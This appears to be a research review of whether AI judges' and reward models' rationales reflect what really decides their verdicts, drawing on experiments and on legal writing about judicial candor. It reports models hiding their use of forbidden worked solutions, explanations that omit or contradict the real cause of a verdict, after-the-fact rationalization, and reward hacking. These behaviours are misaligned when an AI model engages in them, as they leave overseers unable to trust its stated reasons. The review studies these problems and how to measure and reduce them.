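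In Jayarao and colleagues' tests of small Qwen 3 models, the gain from reasoning depended heavily on the type of comparison. Their largest model improved from 77% to 96% on answers to reasoning problems, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat, where it had little room to improve. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 19 points on each of those categories but almost nothing on hard chat comparisons or safety. A very weak model may reason too poorly to benefit.

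The same experiments partly test whether extra computation alone explains the gains. Reasoning used about 2.5 times as much computation as a single run without it, and raised the largest model's accuracy on reasoning problems by 19 points. Combining the verdicts of several runs without reasoning used three times as much computation as a single run, but raised accuracy by less than 1 point. Repeating a quick judgment is therefore no substitute for reasoning. But repeated runs don't build on each other, so a long chain of computation might still help regardless of what the text said.

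*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) ran a similar comparison with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6. On JudgeBench, which largely tests whether an AI judge can identify the correct answer, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1%. On LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks better, the gain was only 1.8 points. The small Qwen3.5-4B gained about 17 or 18 points on both, although the version with reasoning received the answers in only one order.

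Gains have been much smaller in legal comparisons. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Human annotators confirmed the better answer in each pair. Reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2 points for all five models compared. The table compares some of these results with the others.

| AI judge | Comparisons | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change (points) |
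|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% | +19.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Legal tasks | 73.1% | 74.9% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Legal tasks | 76.6% | 75.7% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Legal tasks | 86.2% | 86.9% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% | +18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% | +8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | LLMBar | 87.8% | 89.6% | +1.8 |

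With 1,331 pairs, each legal accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so some of the smallest changes could be chance.

Qwen3-4B gained 19 points from reasoning on one kind of comparison and less than 2 on another, so model size can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning may mainly help an AI judge work out the right answer for itself. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which give a probability for each option without writing any text. When these models also saw a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench without writing a rationale, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

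This could also explain the small gains on legal tasks. Huang and colleagues had most of the competing answers written with the analysis before the conclusion, so the AI judge already had a worked argument to read. It often lacked knowledge of the law. Adding a reference answer raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 77.8% to 86.1%, while reasoning raised it by less than 1 point.

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) found something similar with AI judges that assess answers about images. In their reasoning tasks, the answers in each pair were either both correct or both wrong, so the judge had to compare qualities such as logic and conciseness. Models trained to reason were no better at these comparisons and were worse at noticing trade-offs between criteria. Giving models more computation when they judged helped the strongest one, o4-mini, but had inconsistent effects on the others.

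Fewer experiments remove the visible explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told AI judges to skip the detailed explanation they had been writing before each verdict. On easy pairs, their verdicts generally became less consistent. On hard pairs, many weaker models became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or improved slightly. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, since an AI judge with a stable bias is perfectly consistent.

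Requiring reasons seems to matter even less in legal decisions. Katz and Zamir found that it barely changed language models' responses, in a study that covered about 50,000 decisions across six experiments. The study compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including court judges, on cases where legal rules conflicted with fairness.

Writing out reasons may have made little difference to the decisions because the instructions already settled nearly every case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, in their reasoning as well as their decisions, and models told to do justice disregarded the rules. The models might still respond to reasons for the other side. The experiments also asked models to decide cases, which is somewhat different from comparing two answers.

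Most of these studies report average accuracy or consistency, which can stay nearly the same even when many individual verdicts change. If reasoning corrects 10 verdicts in 100 and makes 8 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points even though 18 verdicts changed. A small change in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning had no influence.

### Reasons from another case

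The most direct replacement experiment on an AI judge uses a rationale made of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to produce a series of vectors in place of its written assessment. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the vectors that normally represent words. The model produces about 75 vectors where a comparable model writes about 600 to 700 tokens, and it is about as accurate.

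The researchers used 398 pairs of answers to test whether these vectors influence the verdict. For each pair, another language model prepared three versions of the rubric, the list of criteria for judging the answers. The first was the original, the second reworded one criterion without changing its meaning, and the third changed that criterion to favor a chosen answer. The changed criterion might reward detail instead of brevity.

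When the reward model used the changed rubric throughout, its preference moved toward the favored answer by an average of 4.58 in log-odds. When the researchers restored the original rubric in the prompt but inserted the vectors the model had produced under the changed one, the preference still moved by 2.75. Vectors from a rubric that was only reworded had a much smaller effect, so most of the movement came from the criterion's meaning.

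The total effect is 4.58, and the indirect effect is 2.75, or about 60% of the total. The remaining 1.83 includes the direct effect of the rubric and any interaction between the rubric and the vectors. If a pair started at even odds, an increase of 2.75 would raise the chance of choosing the favored answer to about 94%, and an increase of 4.58 would raise it to about 99%.

This experiment is good evidence that an AI judge can depend on its intermediate reasoning. However, the vectors may encode the winner as well as the reasons, especially near the end of the series, and their influence did grow as the researchers inserted more of it. The experiment also changed a criterion that was supposed to affect the verdict. Nobody appears to have published the same test with a misleading label and an ordinary written rationale.

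Experiments on agents come closer to ordinary text, but these models choose actions rather than judge answers. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose the better of two actions in simulated household tasks. They tested it on 400 pairs of actions before and after training. In one condition, they pasted in a plausible but wrong rationale and let the model write only its choice.

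| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.3% | 80.8% |
| Correct after a wrong rationale | 2.3% | 50.8% |
| Chose the action the wrong rationale favored | 81.8% | 28.3% |

Removing the reasoning made no difference to the untrained model's accuracy, while it lowered the trained model's by almost 6 points. But when a wrong rationale replaced the reasoning, the untrained model followed it 82% of the time and the trained model only 28%. Both results can be right, because the untrained model's own reasoning was no more accurate than a quick choice, yet the model would act on almost any reasoning it was given. The trained model reasoned better and more often rejected a bad argument. A removal test alone would have missed how easily text could redirect the untrained model.

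In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b reasoning it had written in a different situation. The model had to navigate a small grid described in text, collecting a key and opening a door. The researchers took 396 pairs of decisions in which the model had made different moves, and combined the prompt from one with the beginning of the reasoning from the other. When they made the model choose immediately, it gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the inserted reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in response to that prompt.

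Reasoning transplanted from another grid may also bring in false facts, such as the agent's position in that grid, so the model might reason sensibly about the wrong place. An AI judge is less likely to have this problem when it receives a rationale about the same two answers it is judging.

In another test, Okcu and colleagues added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have chosen less than a 70% chance, the sentence changed its choice every time. When that chance was 95% or more, the sentence still changed the choice in 62.5% of cases, compared with 9.6% for a neutral sentence. The added sentence gave no argument for its conclusion, so a model can follow its written reasoning closely without being persuaded by any reasons in it. It is therefore worth cutting off an AI judge's rationale before it names a winner.

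The grid experiments also show that a model can settle on a choice well before that choice appears in its written reasoning. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, after an average of six changes. When the written reasoning included an explicit choice, the preference almost always stabilized first, typically 523 tokens earlier. Much of the later text may therefore have explained or checked a choice the model had already made. It is unknown whether AI judges do the same, but interrupting their reasoning would work equally well as a test.

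### Inside the network

Editing text can't reveal a leaning that never appears in the text, so some researchers have changed the internal activity of AI judges instead. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open models and ran interventions on 41 of them. They distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Decoding:** a probe can read information about the better answer from the network.
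- **Causal influence:** changing the internal activity changes the verdict.
- **Causal use:** the AI judge actually used that information to reach its verdict.

Evidence for decoding, causal influence or causal use may not support the other two. A probe might detect an answer's length in an AI judge whose verdicts don't depend on length. A researcher might also change a verdict by pushing the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence for decoding and causal influence but leave causal use open.

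Their evidence for decoding comes from a difficult part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is deliberately made more attractive. The verdicts of 50 AI judges agreed with human annotators only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe trained on the same models' internal activity agreed 84.6% of the time. Some of that agreement came from simple features such as length, but the probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of nine such features. The models therefore contained some information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect.

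The researchers tested causal influence by copying internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the verdict changed. They also located some of the biases inside the model. Disabling a few components reduced the preference for answers in a particular position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. Removing the internal direction that represented length turned the preference for longer answers into a slight preference for shorter ones, but did not make the verdicts agree more often with people's.

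Mukherjee and Sitaram measured only the verdicts, but these edits could also be used to study rationales. If removing the length direction made an AI judge stop praising the longer answer as thorough, that would show that length had been shaping its stated reasons.

The researchers found that copying internal activity could typically change the verdict starting 58% of the way through the network, while the verdict only became readable at 91%. These percentages refer to layers, the successive stages of processing a model goes through to produce each token. In a 40-layer model, they correspond to roughly layers 23 and 36. This result isn't evidence that verdicts come before rationales, because both measurements were taken at the position where the model is about to give its verdict. A rationale-first judge has already finished its rationale by then, so even an early layer at that position comes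 after every word of the rationale.

The study also reports that 82% of a biased effect is "indirect", meaning that it passes through other components inside the network before reaching the output, not that it passes through a written rationale.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It used internal activity from before the verdict to predict whether four AI judges would change their choice when the two answers swapped places. The predictions beat a simpler baseline on JudgeBench and also worked on a second benchmark. But that activity may not have come before the rationale, and the paper says its results show prediction, not causal use.

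### Looking for a verdict before the rationale

Finding out when an AI judge decided requires a measurement before it has written any reasons. If the judge writes its rationale first, the probabilities at the verdict come too late, because the verdict only copies a choice already in the text. *Cherry-pick Override* also tried making the model answer with a single letter, to see whether it had considered another verdict. The other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one chance in ten billion, and the options competing with the chosen letter were mostly punctuation.

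*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* predicts a model's answer from its internal activity at the last token before the reasoning starts. The researchers average this activity separately over questions where the model eventually answers yes and questions where it eventually answers no, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the network that separates the two answers. They then predict the answer to a new question from how closely the model's activity on that question points in that direction.

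The probes that Esakkiraja and colleagues trained on tool-calling decisions were over 90% accurate before the first word of reasoning, in both models and on both benchmarks. Accuracy then fell significantly during reasoning. The early signal may have weakened as the model reconsidered, or the model may have begun to store it in a form the probe couldn't read.

No published study appears to have used such a probe on an AI judge that compares two answers and writes its rationale before its verdict. A study that did so would have to vary which answer comes first, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a preference for one position. The probe would also have to predict verdicts better than length and formatting alone do. If a judge usually chooses the longer answer, a probe that detects length will predict its verdicts well even if the judge hasn't yet decided anything.

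A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to give an AI judge the same input twice. It starts both rationales from the same internal state, apart from small numerical differences. If it writes different rationales and reaches different verdicts, the starting state can't have fixed the verdict, so something during the writing must have changed it. Consistent verdicts are harder to interpret, because the judge may have decided at the start, or each rationale may have led it to the same obvious error in the losing answer.

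Even if a probe found an early leaning, the rationale could still affect the verdict. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), another study of agents, swapped models' internal states just before they wrote a judgment on whether an action was safe. In two of the models, Mistral and Gemma, the swap shifted which judgment the model leaned towards. But when the researchers kept the written judgment fixed at "block", the swap had almost no effect on which action the model then preferred. When an intervention changed the written judgment, the effect on the action could be much larger. An early leaning in an AI judge might likewise change the verdict mainly by changing what the judge writes.

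## Does training on reasons make the reasons truer?

Developers can influence an AI judge's rationales through what they reward in training. Most reward only the verdict, so the rationale can drift away from the judge's actual reasons. Suppose a judge can pick the better of two programs equally well by tracing the code to a bug or by noticing which program has tidier comments. Tracing the code takes more steps, with more chances for error, so the judge may learn to rely on the comments.

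### Puzzles that models solve without their reasoning

The most direct test of this drift uses models that solve puzzles instead of judging answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models, mainly a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on 40 kinds of puzzle. The models wrote out their reasoning and then an answer, and only the answer earned a reward.

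The first of the paper's two measures, causal importance, turns the cutting test into a single score. The researchers cut the reasoning after each token k, make the model answer immediately, and record p(k), the probability it gives to the answer it eventually chose. They compare this with p(T), the probability after the full reasoning:

causal importance = average over all k of JS( p(k), p(T) )

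The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when the two probabilities are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the model is almost certain of its answer from the first word, the score is close to zero. If the answer's probability jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, the score is half the maximum.

An AI judge would score lower on this scale even if it relied fully on its reasoning, because it usually chooses between only two options. A judge that stays at 50% until the last word and then becomes certain scores about 31% of the maximum. Yu and colleagues mostly chose puzzles with more than two possible answers, so their scores aren't a benchmark for verdicts.

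The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to follow. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the final answer deleted and gives its own answer, once with the question in view and once without. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A low average means that the reasoning is too vague to point to an answer by itself. A high average is weaker evidence that the reasoning is clear, because reasoning can skip steps and still point to an answer.

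Training made the models more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. The researchers then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. This version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the reasoning version on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on the other tasks. The reasoning seems to have lost its influence mainly where the model could do without it. If AI judges behave the same way, their rationales should lose the most influence over their verdicts on comparisons of tone or style, where reasoning adds little accuracy.

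A few good examples prevented much of the decline. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student. They trained the small model to imitate these explanations, without the final answers, and then rewarded correct answers as before.

| Examples shown first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
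| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Once the model had a useful way to reason, rewarding only its answers strengthened that reasoning, so this kind of reward doesn't inevitably weaken reasoning.

### Comparing an AI judge's reasons with people's

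Two teams have measured the drift in generative reward models and tried to reverse it by rewarding the reasons as well as the verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate, specific reasons and drops generic praise. The AI judge lists five reasons before its verdict, and another model matches them to the human reasons, using each reason at most once and scoring each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total match score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all pairs of answers.

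In one example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred answer B to answer A for four reasons: A never names the product, A uses hashtags, A exceeds the limit, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B, and its rationale gave three of the four reasons, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but its rationale scored zero. It cited B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, without counting any characters. The best of the 19 models in the study averaged about 40%.

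For training, Wang and colleagues multiply a reason score by the verdict score, which is 1 or 0. The reason score gives more credit for matches near the top of the AI judge's list. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or 0.42. If its third and fourth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4) ÷ 4, or 0.21.

Lai and colleagues use a reference rationale for each pair of responses. A second model checks, yes or no, whether the AI judge's rationale names the same deciding factor. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose rationales fail this check. Their training method, R-Align, rewards the judge only when the verdict is right and the rationale passes. They train on HelpSteer3 and on other preference data covering chat, code and mathematics.

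Both teams trained Qwen3 models, and each compared its method with rewarding verdicts alone. The last row of the table comes from R-Align's 14-billion-parameter model, and the other rows come from Wang and colleagues.

| | Before training | Verdicts rewarded | Verdicts and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, general tasks | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human reasons matched, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
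| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 94% | 45% | 99% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 18% | 62% | under 1% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons | 40% | 47% | 29% |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the rationales worse in every row of the table. Accuracy scores would not have revealed this, because in Wang and colleagues' training runs the two kinds of judge learned to pick winners about equally well. In R-Align's tests of two model sizes on three benchmarks, rewarding verdicts alone raised spurious correctness in five of six comparisons, while R-Align's method reduced it below the untrained model's level in all six.

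Wang and colleagues suggest that the one-sided praise comes from models that choose a winner first and then compliment it. But a model could also have learned in training that a line of praise gets as much reward as a careful comparison. Counting the types of reasons models give can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether the matching reasons are the real ones

A rationale's agreement with human reasons is evidence that it is correct, but not that it influenced the verdict or revealed what did. In the kettle example, the AI judge could praise answer B's detail just as an expert would and still not mention the label.

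Human reasons may themselves be rationalizations, for the same reasons court opinions may be. In R-Align's data, many of the reference rationales are rationalizations by design. HelpSteer3 comes with human comments, which Gemini 3 Pro merges into one rationale. For the other two benchmarks and most of the training data, Gemini is shown which answer won and asked to explain why. Its explanations may be sound, but an AI judge that learns to match them learns to write what a capable model would write to defend a known result.

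Lai and colleagues also use Gemini to check whether the other models' rationales match its own. When Gemini is the judge under test, its spurious correctness is only 2% to 6%, the lowest in the study, which may be partly because it is being compared with itself. They had people repeat the matching on 53 cases, and the results agreed closely with Gemini's (F1 of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This supports the matching but doesn't test whether the reference reasons are right.

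The clearest evidence that a judge can give good reasons that don't match its verdict is in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper. They tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. A judge with a reason score of 0.5 and a wrong verdict then gets 0.4 instead of 0. The judge trained this way did slightly better on the benchmarks, averaging 85.5% against 84.6% for multiplication. But its rationale contradicted its own verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% when the scores were multiplied. So a judge can learn to give human-like reasons and pick winners accurately while its reasons and verdicts become less connected. Multiplying the scores removes nearly all the open contradictions, but a rationale that agrees with the verdict may still have had no effect on it.

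Both teams can fairly reply that judges with better reasons train better models. Wang and colleagues used their judges to train a chat model and tested it on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests. On creative writing, the model scored 62% with the judge trained on verdicts alone and 69% with the judge trained on reasons too. On hard prompts, it scored 19% and 21%, with overlapping margins of error.

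Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each of their judges and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. Its average was 53.9 before this training. Using the 14-billion-parameter judge raised the average to 59.1 when the judge had no special training, 59.4 when the judge had been trained on verdicts alone, and 61.7 when it had been trained with R-Align. They also compared the Qwen judge without special training to RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model. The two were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% for the Qwen judge and 74.7% for RRM-32B, but the Qwen judge gave wrong reasons for 40% of its right verdicts and RRM-32B for 59%. The rewards of the chat model trained with RRM-32B rose steadily while its benchmark performance collapsed.

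Across seven judges, the chat model's later performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons, and at 0.37 with accuracy on the same benchmark. The sample is small, and six of the judges derive from two models. The 95% ranges overlap, running from roughly 0.68 to 0.99 for right reasons and from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. The judges' accuracy also varied by only about 3 points, so it had little chance of predicting performance.

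The reply still supports a narrower conclusion. In Lai and colleagues' pipeline, the chat model receives a reward of +1 if the judge prefers its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. The rationale's text isn't part of the reward, so any improvement must come from better verdicts, including on kinds of answer that the benchmarks don't cover. Better reasons may have produced those verdicts, or grading the reasons may have taught the network more about what people value than a single right-or-wrong signal could, improving its verdicts and its rationales separately. Swapping rationales between cases could distinguish these explanations, but neither team reports doing so.

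### Rewarding disclosure

A reward model that reads only an answer and its explanation can't detect what the explanation leaves out, and it may even reward concealment. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows this with scalar reward models that score explanations written by Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, Llama solves math problems. Its prompt includes worked solutions, one of them for the problem it is solving, and an instruction not to use them. In the other task, Llama must fill in a pronoun in a sentence that states someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes.

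Under the instruction, correct math answers lost much of their score if they admitted using the solutions and kept it if they didn't, which created an incentive to hide that use. When the researchers generated 16 answers to each pronoun question and kept the one the larger reward model scored highest, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 57% to 73%. The gap between sentences with the profession and sentences without it grew from 8 to 23 points, so the model relied on the profession more, but admissions rose only from 23% to 33%. In the math task, accuracy rose from 75% to 93% while the benefit of having the solutions shrank slightly, so the extra accuracy came mostly from choosing answers with better mathematics.

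Ferreira and colleagues address this by giving the reward model information that the explanation may have omitted. To remove the cue, they replace the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a word such as "person", and ask the question again. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response stating that it used the cue. A response that leaves out its use of the solutions then has no advantage over one that discloses it.

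Llama was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, built from the reward models' scores. The table shows how often the trained model's explanations were unfaithful. An explanation was unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present and the explanation didn't mention the cue. Each figure is based on the majority result of 16 runs.

| | Math problems | Pronouns |
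|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller reward model, with admissions added | 33.5% | 3.5% |
| Larger reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Larger reward model, with admissions added | 34.6% | 11.1% |

Preference training made explanations less faithful in three of these four cases, and the remedy helped in all four. It helped in 14 of 16 comparisons when single runs and a second version of the remedy are included. On math problems, however, the majority figures stayed higher than before preference training, even with the remedy. The measure can also improve because the model stops using the cue, which would be welcome but is not the same as disclosing that it used the cue.

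This method comes closer to training for disclosure than matching human reasons does, because it checks what changed the answer. Developers could do the same for an AI judge by swapping the labels on two answers and penalizing a rationale that doesn't mention the labels when the swap changes the verdict. They would have to know which cues to test, and they would need to repeat each test to avoid penalizing the judge for random changes.

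### Making the verdict depend on the reasons

Developers can also try to strengthen the reasoning's causal influence on the answer. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Both measures rose whichever one they added, and accuracy stayed about the same. Sufficiency still improved under a stricter version of the measure that deletes restatements of the question, so the models weren't simply copying the question into their reasoning. But a model can earn more reward for causal importance by putting off its decision, whatever the decision is based on.

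Tapwal and colleagues use a prompt instead of training. Their procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The AI judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are now locked. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores, gives a verdict, and justifies it from the notes.

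When shown false labels and then the true ones, the five small models revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts under Proof-Before-Preference, compared with 76% to 85% with the ordinary prompt.

The drawback is far more ties. With no labels, the models rated 82% to 94% of pairs as ties, compared with none under the ordinary prompt. Most of these ties were probably right, since the paired summaries were nearly equal in quality. But a training algorithm can't learn a preference from a tie, and pairs this similar can't be used to measure how often the procedure would miss a real difference.

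Ties could account for much of the improvement, because a judge that has declared a tie has no favored summary to abandon when the labels change. With false labels, Llama picked a winner in only 83 of 1,000 pairs, and it later revised about 50 verdicts. If all those revisions were of the 83 decisive verdicts, it revised 60% of them, not far below its 78% with the ordinary prompt. Gemma picked a winner in 77 pairs and revised about 220 verdicts, so at least 143 of its revisions must have been of ties. The paper doesn't give separate revision rates for ties and decisive verdicts, so the procedure may have done little for the decisive ones.

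The option to declare a tie doesn't fully explain the result, because the ordinary prompt offered it too. A third prompt had the models consider the same four criteria but didn't lock any evidence. They declared ties on 71% to 84% of unlabeled pairs but on only 7% to 21% once false labels were added, and they changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the tie rate hardly changed when labels were added. Collecting quotations first seems to have helped the models keep declaring ties between equally good summaries.

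The lock is only an instruction, though. The prompt still shows the labels, so a label can affect which passages the judge quotes, and the judge can look at it again while scoring. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) describes a way to enforce the restriction inside the network. It uses an attention mask, which limits the earlier tokens a model can draw on, so that the final claim can use the explanation but not the original input. In an AI judge, such a mask would let a label affect the verdict only through the rationale.

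Even then, the words of the rationale might not reveal the label. A model's internal activity as it writes each word can carry information that the word doesn't express. Ananthula and Kumarappan show how far the words and the activity can diverge. In their main experiments, they trained small models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program can check, such as how a piece of code's running time grows with the size of its input. A small classifier also had to predict the correct claim from the model's internal activity during the explanation, and training rewarded both the model and the classifier for correct predictions.

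For code, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without this training. The explanations were fluent, but only about 18% stated the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Given a program that sorts a list, one model gave the correct running time, which grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described adding up a list in a single pass. Giving the classifier's error up to 10,000 times more weight in training made no difference, because the classifier soon became perfect and its error no longer affected the model.

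The models gave wrong explanations because the researchers deliberately trained them on explanations that didn't match the code. The experiment shows that a probe can find the right information in a rationale whose words say something else, but not that models produce such explanations without that training. In a simpler artificial task, replacing the model's internal activity during the explanation changed the final claim in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training. A verdict can therefore depend on the internal activity that accompanies a rationale without depending on what the rationale says. Swapping rationales as text is a better test of whether the words matter, because the model has to rebuild its internal activity from the new prompt.

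Ananthula and Kumarappan propose rewarding the written claims themselves whenever a program confirms them. This would work well for some of an AI judge's reasons, since a program can count the characters in an advertisement or search it for the product's name. Such a program would have caught o3-mini's failure to check the character limit. But a program couldn't check whether a reply to someone upset about a presentation is kind, and confirming that an advertisement is too long wouldn't show that its length decided the verdict.

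## What can an overseer rely on a rationale for?

How far an overseer can rely on a rationale depends on what it is used for. A reason that a program has confirmed may be enough for one purpose but not for another.

| Use | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a verdict is right | Correctness | Compare the rationale with the two answers |
| Finding a hidden bias | Disclosure | Change a cue, then read the rationales where the verdict changed |
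| Correcting verdicts by correcting the reasons | Causal influence | Replace the rationale |
| Holding the AI judge to consistent rules | None of these, only comparison across cases | Apply the stated reason to other pairs |

A rationale can accurately state what decided one verdict without showing whether the AI judge applies the same standard in other cases. Suppose the judge writes that answer A wins because it is shorter. A may in fact be shorter, and that may be why the judge chose it. The judge may still choose the longer answer in the next pair and praise its detail. Neither rationale reveals the inconsistency, so the overseer has to compare the two cases to find it.

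### What an appeal checks

Appeals courts are the law's main safeguard against bad reasons, and they check whether the stated reasons and the law support the result. They don't normally ask what motivated the lower-court judge. If that judge dislikes a tenant but correctly finds that the tenant filed too late, the ruling stands. Juries usually give no reasons, and Schauer (2009) explains in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that the theory behind jury trials normally rules out asking why a jury decided as it did.

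An overseer can check the factual claims in a rationale. If an AI judge writes that answer A gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol, a reviewer can look up the boiling point, and the check works even if the AI judge chose B for some other reason. This review is weakest in close cases. When two answers are about equally good, a competent rationale for either one will pass, so an AI judge that decided every close pair by the author named on each answer could pass every review.

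### Whether court judges should disclose what moved them

Legal scholars disagree about whether an opinion should also report the court judge's real grounds. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, distinguishes the duty of sincerity, which means believing the reasons one gives, from the duty of disclosure, which means giving all the reasons that matter. People often conflate the two as candor. A court judge who has two sufficient reasons and publishes only one is sincere, but it is debatable whether the judge is candid.

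Critics of strict candor argue that courts sometimes need to hold something back to protect their legitimacy, to get the public to obey controversial rulings, to keep legal doctrine coherent or to let a divided panel agree. Scott Altman argues that court judges who wrongly believe that rules settle their cases may restrain themselves more than those who see how much choice they have. Defenders of candor reply that open reasons limit judges' power, guide lower courts and build trust. Schwartzman points out that both sides' predictions are speculative, and argues instead from principle that courts owe the people affected by their rulings a justification those people can examine, because courts use the force of the state. People can't examine a court's real reasons if it publishes reasons it doesn't believe.

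Krotoszynski (2022) adds that lawyers need to know whether to argue the stated rule or the one the court actually follows. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, takes a middle position, arguing that court judges have a duty to offer only arguments they think valid, to avoid deliberately misleading readers and to make their reasoning intelligible. Judges normally breach no duty by leaving out other parts of their thinking, even decisive ones, although an ideal opinion would include the moral and policy views behind the result.

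Schauer is more skeptical about how much candor matters. He says it is already conventional wisdom that judicial opinions present a choice as though earlier cases had compelled it. He thinks people exaggerate the importance of candor as long as an accurate report of the decision remains mostly an aspiration.

Most of the arguments for reticence don't apply to AI judges used in training, because there is no public or colleague to persuade. But Krotoszynski's point applies more strongly. A chat model in training learns the rule the AI judge follows, regardless of the judge's rationales, so inaccurate rationales mislead only the overseers who read them. These overseers need disclosure, which is more than Fallon's minimum requires of a court.

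### Whether reasons commit an AI judge

Schauer gives a different argument for taking stated reasons seriously, and it works even if the reasons didn't cause the decision. A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says they give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa shouldn't be surprised to be asked to support another charity that does the same. They now need a good reason to refuse, such as having run out of money.

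A court likewise commits itself when it gives a reason, because other people will rely on that reason. Schauer compares this commitment to a promise. It is only presumptive, and courts sometimes break it. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court struck down agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when courts enforce it. That reasoning would have covered a great many discriminatory wills and contracts, but the Court didn't follow it in later cases. Commitment also has a drawback, since a broad reason binds a court in cases it can't yet foresee. Sherwin, responding to Schauer's work, notes that modern court judges openly accept that they make law for future cases when they explain their decisions.

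An AI judge can't make this kind of commitment by itself. In court, lawyers cite earlier opinions, and the court must then follow them or explain why not. An AI judge has no memory of praising brevity in an earlier verdict, and nobody in the training pipeline objects when it later praises length.

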